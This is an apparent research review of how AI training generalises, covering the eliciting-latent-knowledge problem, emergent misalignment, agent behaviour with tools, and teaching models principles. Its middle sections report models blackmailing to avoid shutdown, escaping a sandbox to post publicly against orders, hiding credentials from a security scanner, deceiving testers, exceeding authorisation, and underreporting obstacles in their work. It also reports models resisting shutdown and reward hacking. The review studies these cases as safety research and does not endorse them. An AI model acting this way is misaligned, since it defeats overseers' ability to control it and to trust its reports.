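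Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, studied this problem using a model that predicts what cameras will show. A computer searches for actions whose predicted results look good on camera. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine whatever is happening. The model may well represent the tampering internally, because it needs that information to predict the picture. The problem is getting the model to report what it represents.

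The standard example is a diamond in a vault. Developers train a part of the system, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond safe?" People supply the answers in cases simple enough for them to understand. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two rules that the reporter might learn. Direct translation turns the model's representation of events into terms that people understand. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage alone and gives that as the answer.

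| What happened | What the camera shows | Labeller's answer | Direct translation | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | The diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty case | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | The diamond | No label | Gone | Safe |

The rules agree on both labelled cases and differ only when the camera is hacked, so a perfect training score does not show which one the reporter has learned. A human simulator has to give the same answer in any two situations that look identical on camera, while direct translation can give different answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals that uses this difference by rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening.

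In instruction following, the equivalent of the hacked camera is a response that looks right but is wrong. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract, and the model leaves out an awkward clause that a labeller would not notice is missing. "Summarise the contract" and "write something the labeller will accept as a summary" then call for different responses. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes this as a choice between telling the truth and telling people what they already believe, and argues that training gives an AI no reason to prefer either.

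That last claim may be too strong, because one of the rules may be easier to learn even though the labels do not distinguish between them. Some critics of the wider worry argue that this is an empirical question, which depends on how hard it is to deceive people compared with doing the task properly, and on how the particular system generalises. The persona selection model gives some reason for optimism, because honest experts are familiar characters in pretraining text, but flatterers are familiar characters there too.

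An example from Marks and colleagues shows that even a character's honesty can be ambiguous. Suppose developers train a model to be generally knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might portray a well-informed character who lies, or it might switch, for those questions only, to a truthful character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The training responses would be the same in both cases, but a character who lies about the Olympics may also lie about other things.

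### When an unwanted rule spreads

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In a well-known example from the video game CoinRun, an AI agent learned to reach the place in a level where there was always a coin during training. When the coin was no longer there, the agent still went to the same place. Training had correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but the goal of reaching that place fitted the rewards equally well.

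Language models can also learn accidental rules. The mathematics data that Hewitt and colleagues used marks each final answer with four hash signs and a number. After training on it, the model answered ordinary questions in prose but still typically ended its replies with four hash signs and a number. This did little harm and was easy to see. The hedging that spread from InstructGPT's labels was harder to notice, because users sometimes want cautious answers.

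Emergent misalignment is a more serious case. Betley and colleagues (2025), whose results Marks and colleagues summarise, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. In unrelated conversations, the model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the training data was about harming people. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century.

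The persona selection model has a natural explanation for both. Someone who hides security flaws in code they were asked to write is probably careless or malicious, and someone who uses old bird names probably lives in the past. If training makes the Assistant more like such a person, it will also take on that person's other traits.

The best test of this explanation keeps the code the same but changes the training prompts to explicitly ask for insecure code. Writing it is then no longer a sign of bad character, because the model is only doing as it was told. Models trained this way, a technique called inoculation prompting, do not become broadly misaligned. It is difficult to attribute the difference to the code, since models trained with and without the explicit request learn to write essentially the same code.

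Wang and colleagues (2025) found a possible mechanism in GPT-4o, an internal feature that became more active in versions of the model that had become misaligned. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In this case at least, the shared-features and persona explanations seem to describe the same thing at different levels of detail.

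Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but much stronger on some questions than on others. We might expect a single change of character to have a more uniform effect, unless some questions give the character less opportunity to show.

Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but became less misaligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, so the broad change doesn't seem to be an accident of one particular schedule. They could also use the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers could eventually use this to identify the riskiest questions before training, though they would still have to test the model afterwards.

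The same effect might help a developer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looks at training good traits deliberately.

### When some of the labels are wrong

Labellers make mistakes, and some matter much more than others. Marks and colleagues discuss the idea that fine-tuning works roughly like updating on evidence, with each training example making some hypotheses about the Assistant more likely and others less. They think the strict version is probably too strong, but it is useful for a rough calculation.

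Take the vault again, and suppose that direct translation starts out as the favourite by 100 to 1. Suppose also that both rules allow for a 5% chance that any label is a slip. Each kind of label then has a different effect on the odds:

| Label | Probability under direct translation | Probability under the human simulator | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, correctly labelled "safe" | 95% | 95% | None |
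| Diamond in place, labelled "gone" by a slip | 5% | 5% | None |
| Theft that the labeller detects, labelled "gone" | 95% | 95% | None |
| Theft hidden by a hacked camera, labelled "safe" | 5% | 95% | 19 to 1 for the human simulator |

Two labels of the last kind multiply the odds by 361, to about 3.6 to 1 in favour of the human simulator. In a set of 1,000 labels, that is an error rate of 0.2%. Fifty careless mistakes on ordinary cases would not change the odds at all. The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk, which depends much more on whether the errors follow a pattern that a rival rule predicts.

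The table also shows why more labels from the same people may not help. The human simulator predicts whatever the labellers will say, so it matches their labels even when they correctly detect a theft. To favour direct translation, a developer needs labels from someone with better information, such as a person who has opened the vault. But a reporter could then learn to simulate that person, and this rule would still differ from direct translation on anything that person could not detect.

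Real training won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but a few examples can matter, as Clymer and colleagues found with reward models. The few examples they swapped in had correct labels, so a few good examples can also repair a bad rule, provided somebody notices the problem and knows the right answer.

Relying on fewer labels makes each one more important. A developer who relies on generalisation wants labels for some tasks to influence behaviour on others, but mistakes in those labels can spread in the same way. If the developer labelled every kind of task instead, they could hope that a mistake about code would affect only code. Some of the money saved on labels should therefore go towards checking the ones that remain. Quality also directly affects helpfulness. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,000 answers from Stack Exchange, filtering the answers for quality and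 style raised its average score by half a point on a six-point scale.

Tests also have to cover tasks outside the training data. Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing a model fine-tuned for one narrow purpose as thoroughly as a general-purpose chatbot. A test of programming alone would not have revealed the misalignment that Betley and colleagues found. If the labellers can be fooled, as they might be when weak supervisors train a stronger model, a test that relies on their judgement will miss the same errors they missed when labelling the training data.

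## From chat training to agents that use tools

Most of the tests described so far require a model to write text. In an agentic task, the model instead takes a series of actions with tools, such as reading email, running programs or editing files. People usually see the result but not every step. A model that learned from chats to refuse harmful requests may not behave as well when it is using tools to pursue a goal and isn't talking with anyone.

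Anthropic's Claude 4 models, its most advanced in mid-2025, sometimes behaved much worse. In one test with a fictional scenario, the model's goal is to serve American interests and its job is to answer email. It learns from the emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Claude and models from several other companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of this test and two others, in which the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, and they describe the larger Claude Opus 4 as more prone to such behaviour.

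Models that chose blackmail often used their instructions to justify it. One reasoned that blackmail was an ethical grey area, but that its main directive was to serve American interests and it could not do so once wiped. Nobody had asked for blackmail or ruled it out. Following instructions well includes respecting limits that are too obvious to state, and people had taught Claude about those limits almost entirely through chat.

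### What the safety training left out

When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of the reinforcement learning for harmlessness consisted of conversations with a user, without tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. The behaviour might have spread from another part of training, such as capabilities training. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI acts in such a story. They now think the gap was largely responsible.

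Some of their evidence comes from fixing the problem. Better examples in the safety fine-tuning reduced the misbehaviour considerably. So did training the base model on stories about well-behaved AI systems, with the later fine-tuning unchanged. Both results are consistent with a gap in the original training. But good examples could also counteract misbehaviour that another part of training had taught, so these results are only moderate evidence that a gap was the cause.

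More direct evidence about the cause comes from another experiment, in which the models' alignment kept improving as reinforcement learning went on, even in a model that had received none of the new training. If reinforcement learning had been teaching Claude to misbehave, alignment should have worsened, so this counts against the idea that the safety training rewarded blackmail. It is much weaker evidence about capability training, because the experiment used a small model and only training tasks that target harmlessness. A side effect of capability training could still have contributed to the misbehavior.

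In one attempt to fix Claude's behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and used the reward model from RLHF to select good responses for fine-tuning. This worked less well than having a prompted language model screen out responses containing misbehaviour. The researchers believe the reward model, like Claude, was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in these situations. If so, adding unlabelled agentic prompts to reinforcement learning would not have reliably fixed the problem.

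### The AI's name and the unused tools

If Claude was treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story, its behaviour might depend on which character it was playing. Kutasov and colleagues checked this by changing only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name.

The name doesn't change whether sabotage is acceptable, so the effect of the safety training must have come to depend partly on the name. This fits the persona selection model, since the training would have shaped Claude's character and not the others. A simpler possible explanation is that the word "Claude" makes a prompt look more like the safety training data. Either way, slipping out of character can't fully explain the misbehaviour, which was still quite common under the name Claude.

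Kutasov and colleagues also tried making the training conversations look more like agentic work. They started with chats in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into complying. They left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions (descriptions of tools the model may call) and made the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) longer and more varied. Some system prompts described a situation that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present.

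Even so, models trained on a mixture that included these conversations improved faster on the agentic tests. The post's introduction calls the reduction in misbehaviour substantial, while the detailed results call it small but significant, which is the safer reading. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

If every example of good conduct comes from a plain chat, the examples fit the rule "refuse harmful requests in a chat" as well as "refuse harmful requests". Adding tools to the prompt plausibly helps because it rules out the narrower rule, even if the model never uses them. This takes little work, since nobody has to write new requests, but a developer has to notice that the training data always lacks some feature of real use. Anthropic noticed after Claude 4 had already failed the tests.

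### How well skill carries over

Claude 4 was able to use an email account, but it used the account for something it shouldn't have. Skill at agentic tasks seems to carry over fairly well to unfamiliar ones.

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer's terminal. They took an agent with 8 billion parameters that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. A program checked the result of each task. The tasks fell into eight domains. One version of the agent trained on all eight and another on only two, debugging and systems. These are the shares of about 300 held-out tasks that each version solved:

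| Domain of the test tasks | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on two domains | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (in both) | 43.5% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| Systems (in both) | 26.2% | 46.4% | 52.4% |
| Build | 34.4% | 45.9% | 42.6% |
| Data | 29.2% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| Graph | 28.1% | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| Numerical | 45.5% | 57.6% | 69.7% |
| Security | 21.9% | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| Text | 44.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
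| All tasks | 32.3% | 49.2% | 53.9% |

Training on two domains produced nearly four-fifths of the overall gain, and performance improved in every untrained domain. Versions trained on four and six domains scored 53.6% and 55.2%, about the same as the version trained on all eight. Differences within single domains are unreliable because each domain had fewer than 40 test tasks on average. The two-domain version trained on only about 800 of about 3,500 tasks, so some of its shortfall may come from fewer tasks rather than less variety.

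Yao and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly teaches habits of work, such as looking around before acting or giving up on an approach that keeps failing, and that the agent combines these habits with specific skills it already has. They tried to predict which tasks the trained agent had solved, using either its habits or the skills it had displayed. Given one solved and one unsolved task, predictions based on habits ranked the solved one higher 74% of the time, compared with about 55% for predictions based on skills and 50% for guessing.

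A correlation like this doesn't show which habits cause success. When Yao and colleagues rewarded the agent for checking its work before finishing, it checked more often but solved no more tasks. Penalising it for repeating itself did help. Gains were smaller outside the training collection, where the full version of their method raised the average score on four benchmarks from 12.5 to 19.4 out of 100.

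The setting in which an agent works seems to matter more than the subject. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and decides what it sees next. In Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, one model trained on everyday office tasks in a simple harness called ZeroClaw. Another trained on the same tasks in ZeroClaw and two more elaborate harnesses, OpenClaw and Codex. They then tested both models in all three:

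| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three harnesses | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw alone produced 35% of the gain available in OpenClaw and 23% of that available in Codex. The agents in the terminal study kept far more of their gain when the subject changed, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks. Testing in OpenClaw and Codex was also awkward because neither easily accepts custom tools, so Yu and colleagues had to describe the tools in separate files.

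Still, the results suggest one reason chat training might not carry over to agents. Moving from chat to an agentic task changes the whole setting, including what the prompt looks like and what the model can do next. Training in several settings raised the score even in the original setting, from 46.0% to 48.5%. Adding unused tools to Anthropic's safety training is a milder way of varying the setting.

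Both studies measure success by whether the agent completed the task. An agent that ignored a restriction would score as well as one that followed it, unless the checker tests for violations. Checkers are often unreliable even for completion. Yao and colleagues found at least one quality problem in more than 60% of the training tasks in the public collection they started from.

In an earlier experiment on a different collection, the researchers gave partial credit for unfinished work. An agent with a narrow range of skills learned to stop early and claim it had finished. Its scores rose on tasks like those in training and fell on outside tests. The same reward did not cause this problem in an agent with a wider range of skills, perhaps because that agent could earn it honestly.

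### The model that posted to GitHub

An agent can get much better at completing tasks without getting any better at respecting limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the contest's instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

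The model found a significant improvement and followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox was meant to block outside access, so it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cite it.

The instructions were arguably unclear, since two of them conflicted. But a competent employee would have followed "only to Slack", because it came from the people who had set the task, while the other instruction came from a general web page. The sandbox was a further hint. The conflict may explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it spent an hour working to get past a barrier.

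Earlier models apparently made the same choice. OpenAI writes that they were less persistent, failed to find a weakness and gave up on the GitHub part. If so, they had not learned the right rule either, and only their lack of skill or patience kept them within the limits. They would have passed a test that recorded only what they posted. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on past good behaviour, because a more capable model can fail where its predecessors succeeded, even if the rule it learned is no worse than theirs.

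Long tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent bypasses a restriction at 1% of the obstacles it meets, independently each time. It has a 5% chance of doing so at least once on a short task with 5 obstacles, and an 87% chance on a long task with 200. A rate of misbehaviour that developers would barely notice in chat can therefore make an agent unusable.

OpenAI found some direct evidence that instruction following weakened over time. Its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that instruction following generalises poorly from short tasks to long ones. However, forgetting can't explain a second incident, in which the model disguised a login credential and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this so a security scanner would not recognise it.

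The reward may also have encouraged this behaviour. A model rewarded only for finishing can learn to treat every barrier as an obstacle, even one that somebody put there deliberately. The post does not describe the rewards, so this is a guess. OpenAI could test it by measuring whether violations become more common as reinforcement learning proceeds. It could also give the model the same conflict in a ten-minute task, and if the violations disappeared, the length of the work would be to blame. Another test would be to spell out that the Slack instruction applies even if the contest asks for a public entry. If that stopped the violations, the cause would be the wording of the original instructions.

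OpenAI's existing tests had missed the problem. Staff found it while using the model under supervision, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that tracks a whole task, since each step can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It judged everything they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out.

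### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but decided against it in late September. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

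Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls model laziness. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within the permitted scope. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* likewise presents the problem as a choice between persistence and avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

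This case is stronger evidence for wrong incentives. If a model becomes more persistent and worse at respecting limits in the same version, that suggests training may have rewarded completion without penalising overstepping enough. But the model could also have been rewarded for persistence on tasks where it was appropriate and carried it over to tasks where it wasn't, which would be a failure of generalisation as well. The two explanations are hard to separate without knowing which tasks the training included. When it shelved the model, OpenAI said only that it would investigate the cause.

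Unclear instructions seem a weaker explanation, though the best evidence is about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its scope even after being told explicitly that anything unlisted was off limits. Clearer wording would not have helped much in those tests, but it might help with ordinary requests, where users seldom list everything an agent must leave alone.

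In November 2026, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model's documents, slides and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. But thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI is still investigating why.

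A model can thus produce better documents on request while reporting less fully how it made them. Incomplete reports are a particular problem for supervision, because a person who can't watch every step relies on the agent's report to decide what to check.

OpenAI has also relied on restrictions that work regardless of what rule a model has learned. Bloomberg reports that the company briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This is a sensible precaution during training, but many of customers' tasks need the internet. Tests before release are also becoming harder to interpret, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

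## Teaching principles instead of labelling each behaviour

Monitors and restricted internet access limit the damage when a model misbehaves, but they don't teach it to behave better. Developers can't write an example for every situation an agent might meet, but they can teach a principle with a limited set of examples or documents and rely on the model to apply it in situations nobody labelled. If this works, people can spend their time writing principles rather than judging each behaviour.

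Teaching models principles goes back at least to Constitutional AI, introduced by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022. They had a model criticise and revise its own responses using a written set of principles, then reinforced those principles with AI feedback. Kundu and colleagues (2023) studied whether the principles need to be specific. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes their answer as a partial no. The single principle of doing what is best for humanity worked to some extent, even for problems missing from a handwritten list of bad traits. In deliberative alignment, Guan and colleagues (2024) trained models to reason through a written safety specification before answering, which improved their behaviour in unfamiliar safety scenarios.

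### Right actions with and without reasons

Claude 4's failures on Anthropic's agentic tests gave the company a good chance to test the approach. Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like the ones it had failed. They used a language model to screen out misbehaviour, which left about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) for fine-tuning.

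Every remaining transcript showed the right action in a situation very like the test, yet misbehaviour only fell from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then added instructions to the model's system prompt, collected its responses, and removed the instructions before training on those responses. The most effective instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to leave final decisions to humans even when it thought a rule was unjust. This training cut misbehaviour to about 3%. With a larger set of 85 million tokens, misbehaviour fell to about 1%.

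In two sample responses, neither AI misbehaves, but only the one with the instructions gives much attention to why it shouldn't. Without the instructions, an AI that assesses damaged boats reasons at length about how unsafe its rival is, then declines in one sentence to sabotage it. With them, an AI under similar pressure considers its duty not to falsify records and decides to object to the unfair comparison through proper channels.

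The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, since the results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts. It is less clear whether the reasons themselves caused it, because the instructions also encouraged honesty and deference to humans, and may have changed the responses in other ways.

Training so close to a test also makes the test less informative, because a model can do well on it and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

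### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset looked much less like the test. Its users face ethical dilemmas and ask Claude for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the software take only easily reversible measures without approval.

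Kutasov and colleagues made the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave, into sections.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's request.
4. Claude reviewed the request and improved it, for example by making it sound more like a real person.
5. Claude answered, with instructions to follow the constitution.
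6. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

The results were:

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of this kind | 22% |
| Situations like the test, right actions only | 15% |
| Situations like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
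| Advice, without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice, without step 6 | 19% |

The post's introduction gives the rate after training on advice as zero, but its description of the rewriting step implies about 1%. Training on the advice worked as well as training on the enlarged dataset, with about 1/28 of the tokens. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on situations like the test. This is better evidence that it had learned something general.

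Without the final rewrite, training on the advice left misbehaviour only three points lower than with no training, even though the conversations still concerned ethical dilemmas and Claude had still been instructed to follow the constitution when answering. The subject of the conversations therefore can't explain the improvement. The quality of the answers mattered far more, and it came from much the same self-revision that Bai and colleagues had used in 2022.

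People wrote the constitution and the guidance for each step, but they do not need to judge individual answers. The pipeline relies instead on a model that can recognise a good answer when given the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 to write the examples, rather than the larger and more capable Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove.

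Other researchers have since adapted the approach to an open model. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude models write documents and questions about a constitution, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, given the constitution in its instructions, answers the questions. A Claude model then checks answers against the constitution to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. If Claude misinterprets the constitution, the error could enter the training at several stages.

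### Do the reasons do the work?

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested whether reasons help to teach a much simpler behaviour. They trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. It did so only 10.3% of the time, but the rate rose to 94.5% when every training answer began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}".

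A control makes this weaker evidence for stating the reason than it first appears. De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has nothing to do with boxes. The rate was still 62.5%, so the irrelevant sentence produced about 62% of the gain. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. They have no explanation for this. Possibly the model learned to write the sentence before any answer, and the sentence then served as a cue for the box.

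The sentence about boxes gives a policy but no reason for it. Two other experiments used fuller reasoning. Qwen3.5 4B showed more concern for animals after training on advice that explained why animal suffering matters than after training on similar advice with only practical reasons. In the other, researchers trained the model to argue against being shut down, and the most explicit reasons produced the strongest resistance in new situations. Reasons can therefore spread a bad trait as well as a good one, which makes mistakes in the principles more serious.

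The trained model showed the trait more strongly when it learned from reasoning written by GPT-4.1 than from its own, but it did worse on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, also lowered GPQA scores, so the teacher's quality doesn't seem to be the problem. The researchers think the reasoning has to resemble what the trained model would write itself.

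### Constitution documents and stories

A model can also learn principles from text that contains no conversations. In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers take a model that has only been pretrained and train it further on documents written by an AI. Kutasov and colleagues generated imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed Claude's constitution, as well as fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. They then fine-tuned the model on a small set of ordinary conversations so that it could act as an assistant.

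With a large set of documents and an emphasis on stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures measure blackmail alone, in a model that had received much less safety training, so they are not comparable with the 22% and 3% above. A 19% blackmail rate is still far too high, but none of the documents described the test. The rate was still falling as the researchers added documents, up to about 350 million tokens.

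Adding about 12,000 of the stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Many were about undramatic events, such as a difficult conversation with a user. The narrator could describe how the AI character reached a decision, set limits or coped with criticism, which is difficult to do naturally in a chat. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological detail was necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI systems would have worked.

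Training on documents taught facts about the constitution better than training on chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest that this is because models already learn facts from documents during pretraining. A model trained on chats may learn only that the assistant tends to make such claims, whether or not they are true.

The models that knew the constitution best also tended to blackmail less, so they had probably done more than memorise it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this. A model can learn a great deal about a character called Claude without fully adopting its views, which would also fit the finding that Sonnet 4 behaved worse under other names.

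Some researchers begin this teaching earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models resist later training and revert to tendencies learned in pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) therefore trains models to follow a constitution from the start of pretraining. These models followed the constitution better, especially on hard questions, and ranked values differently in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted.

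### The same examples, different values

Documents can also influence which rule a model learns from ambiguous examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their examples included a preference for cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese.

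They wrote two specifications, one for each of the first two explanations. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about affordability and another on documents about American values, then fine-tuned both on identical cheese conversations. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect, so the cheese conversations helped even though they did not identify the value.

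This is the same ambiguity as in the diamond vault, where two rules fit all the labels. The result suggests that a developer could favour the intended rule by explaining it beforehand. But the cheese example is an easy case, because the model had no particular reason to prefer either explanation and the training never rewarded the wrong one.

Li and colleagues then tried a specification about self-preservation on agentic tests much like the blackmail scenario. The fine-tuning used only single-message conversations. These were the rates of misbehaviour:

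| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The test looked nothing like the training conversations, but its subject matter was much closer to theirs. The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why the ends may not justify the means, and the test measures exactly these failures. The result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody anticipated when writing the specification.

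The documents also reduced the number of examples needed. On Qwen3, training with documents matched the results of 60 times as many examples when the examples had no written reasoning, and 10 times as many when they did. This advantage disappeared with enough examples that included reasoning, because both methods then brought misbehaviour close to zero. Documents seem most useful when good examples are scarce.

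Li and colleagues also asked whether a specification should explain its rules or add more of them. They wrote three versions of the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one divided the rules into many smaller ones. Both the explanations and the smaller rules improved behaviour. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

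### When a few examples disagree with the principle

The midtraining study and Anthropic's advice experiments share some authors, so outside tests are particularly useful here. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an imaginary world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter that never mentions cost or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of replay text and documents describing dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

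When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This reproduces the cheese result with a larger model and a more complicated task.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The same number of contrary examples also affected a model trained on documents about maximising profit, which chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time before and 46% after.

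The other 98% of the examples fitted both rules equally well, so only the 164 contained information about which rule to follow. Those 164 had the same outsized effect as the two mislabelled thefts in the vault calculation.

Talking to the model would not have revealed the change. Models trained on the charter documents recited the charter, and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit, about as often after the contrary examples were added as before.

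The experiment closest to this report's question tested whether models follow rules that no fine-tuning example demonstrated. The charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples covered five. Models followed those five equally well with or without the charter documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

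In another experiment, which used an invented version of Python, fine-tuning models on some rules made them less likely to follow the others. Describing a behaviour therefore seems to be a poor substitute for showing it, at least in these artificial settings. Most results come from one training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that frontier developers may have better methods.

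Part of the contrast with Anthropic's results may come from the kind of rule. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for how many requirements a learner must see to do well on the others. Any guarantee depends on how the seen and unseen requirements are connected. The charter's clauses are fairly arbitrary, such as which crew takes precedence in a tie, so learning five of them helps little with the others. Refusing to blackmail someone and advising a user not to deceive their employer have much more in common.

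### Whether the teaching survives later training

A principle also has to persist through later training. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two released versions of Qwen3 32B from the midtraining study on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the version that had been trained only on examples lost 88% of its improvement on the agentic tests, compared with 39% for the version that had been trained on the documents first. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large.

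Both versions had also lost some ability on GPQA, which the midtraining post does not mention. De la Fuente and Conmy restored most of Qwen3's GPQA score while keeping misbehaviour low by mixing ordinary questions that the model had answered itself into the fine-tuning data. Adding the ordinary answers after fine-tuning also restored the score, but it weakened the good behaviour.

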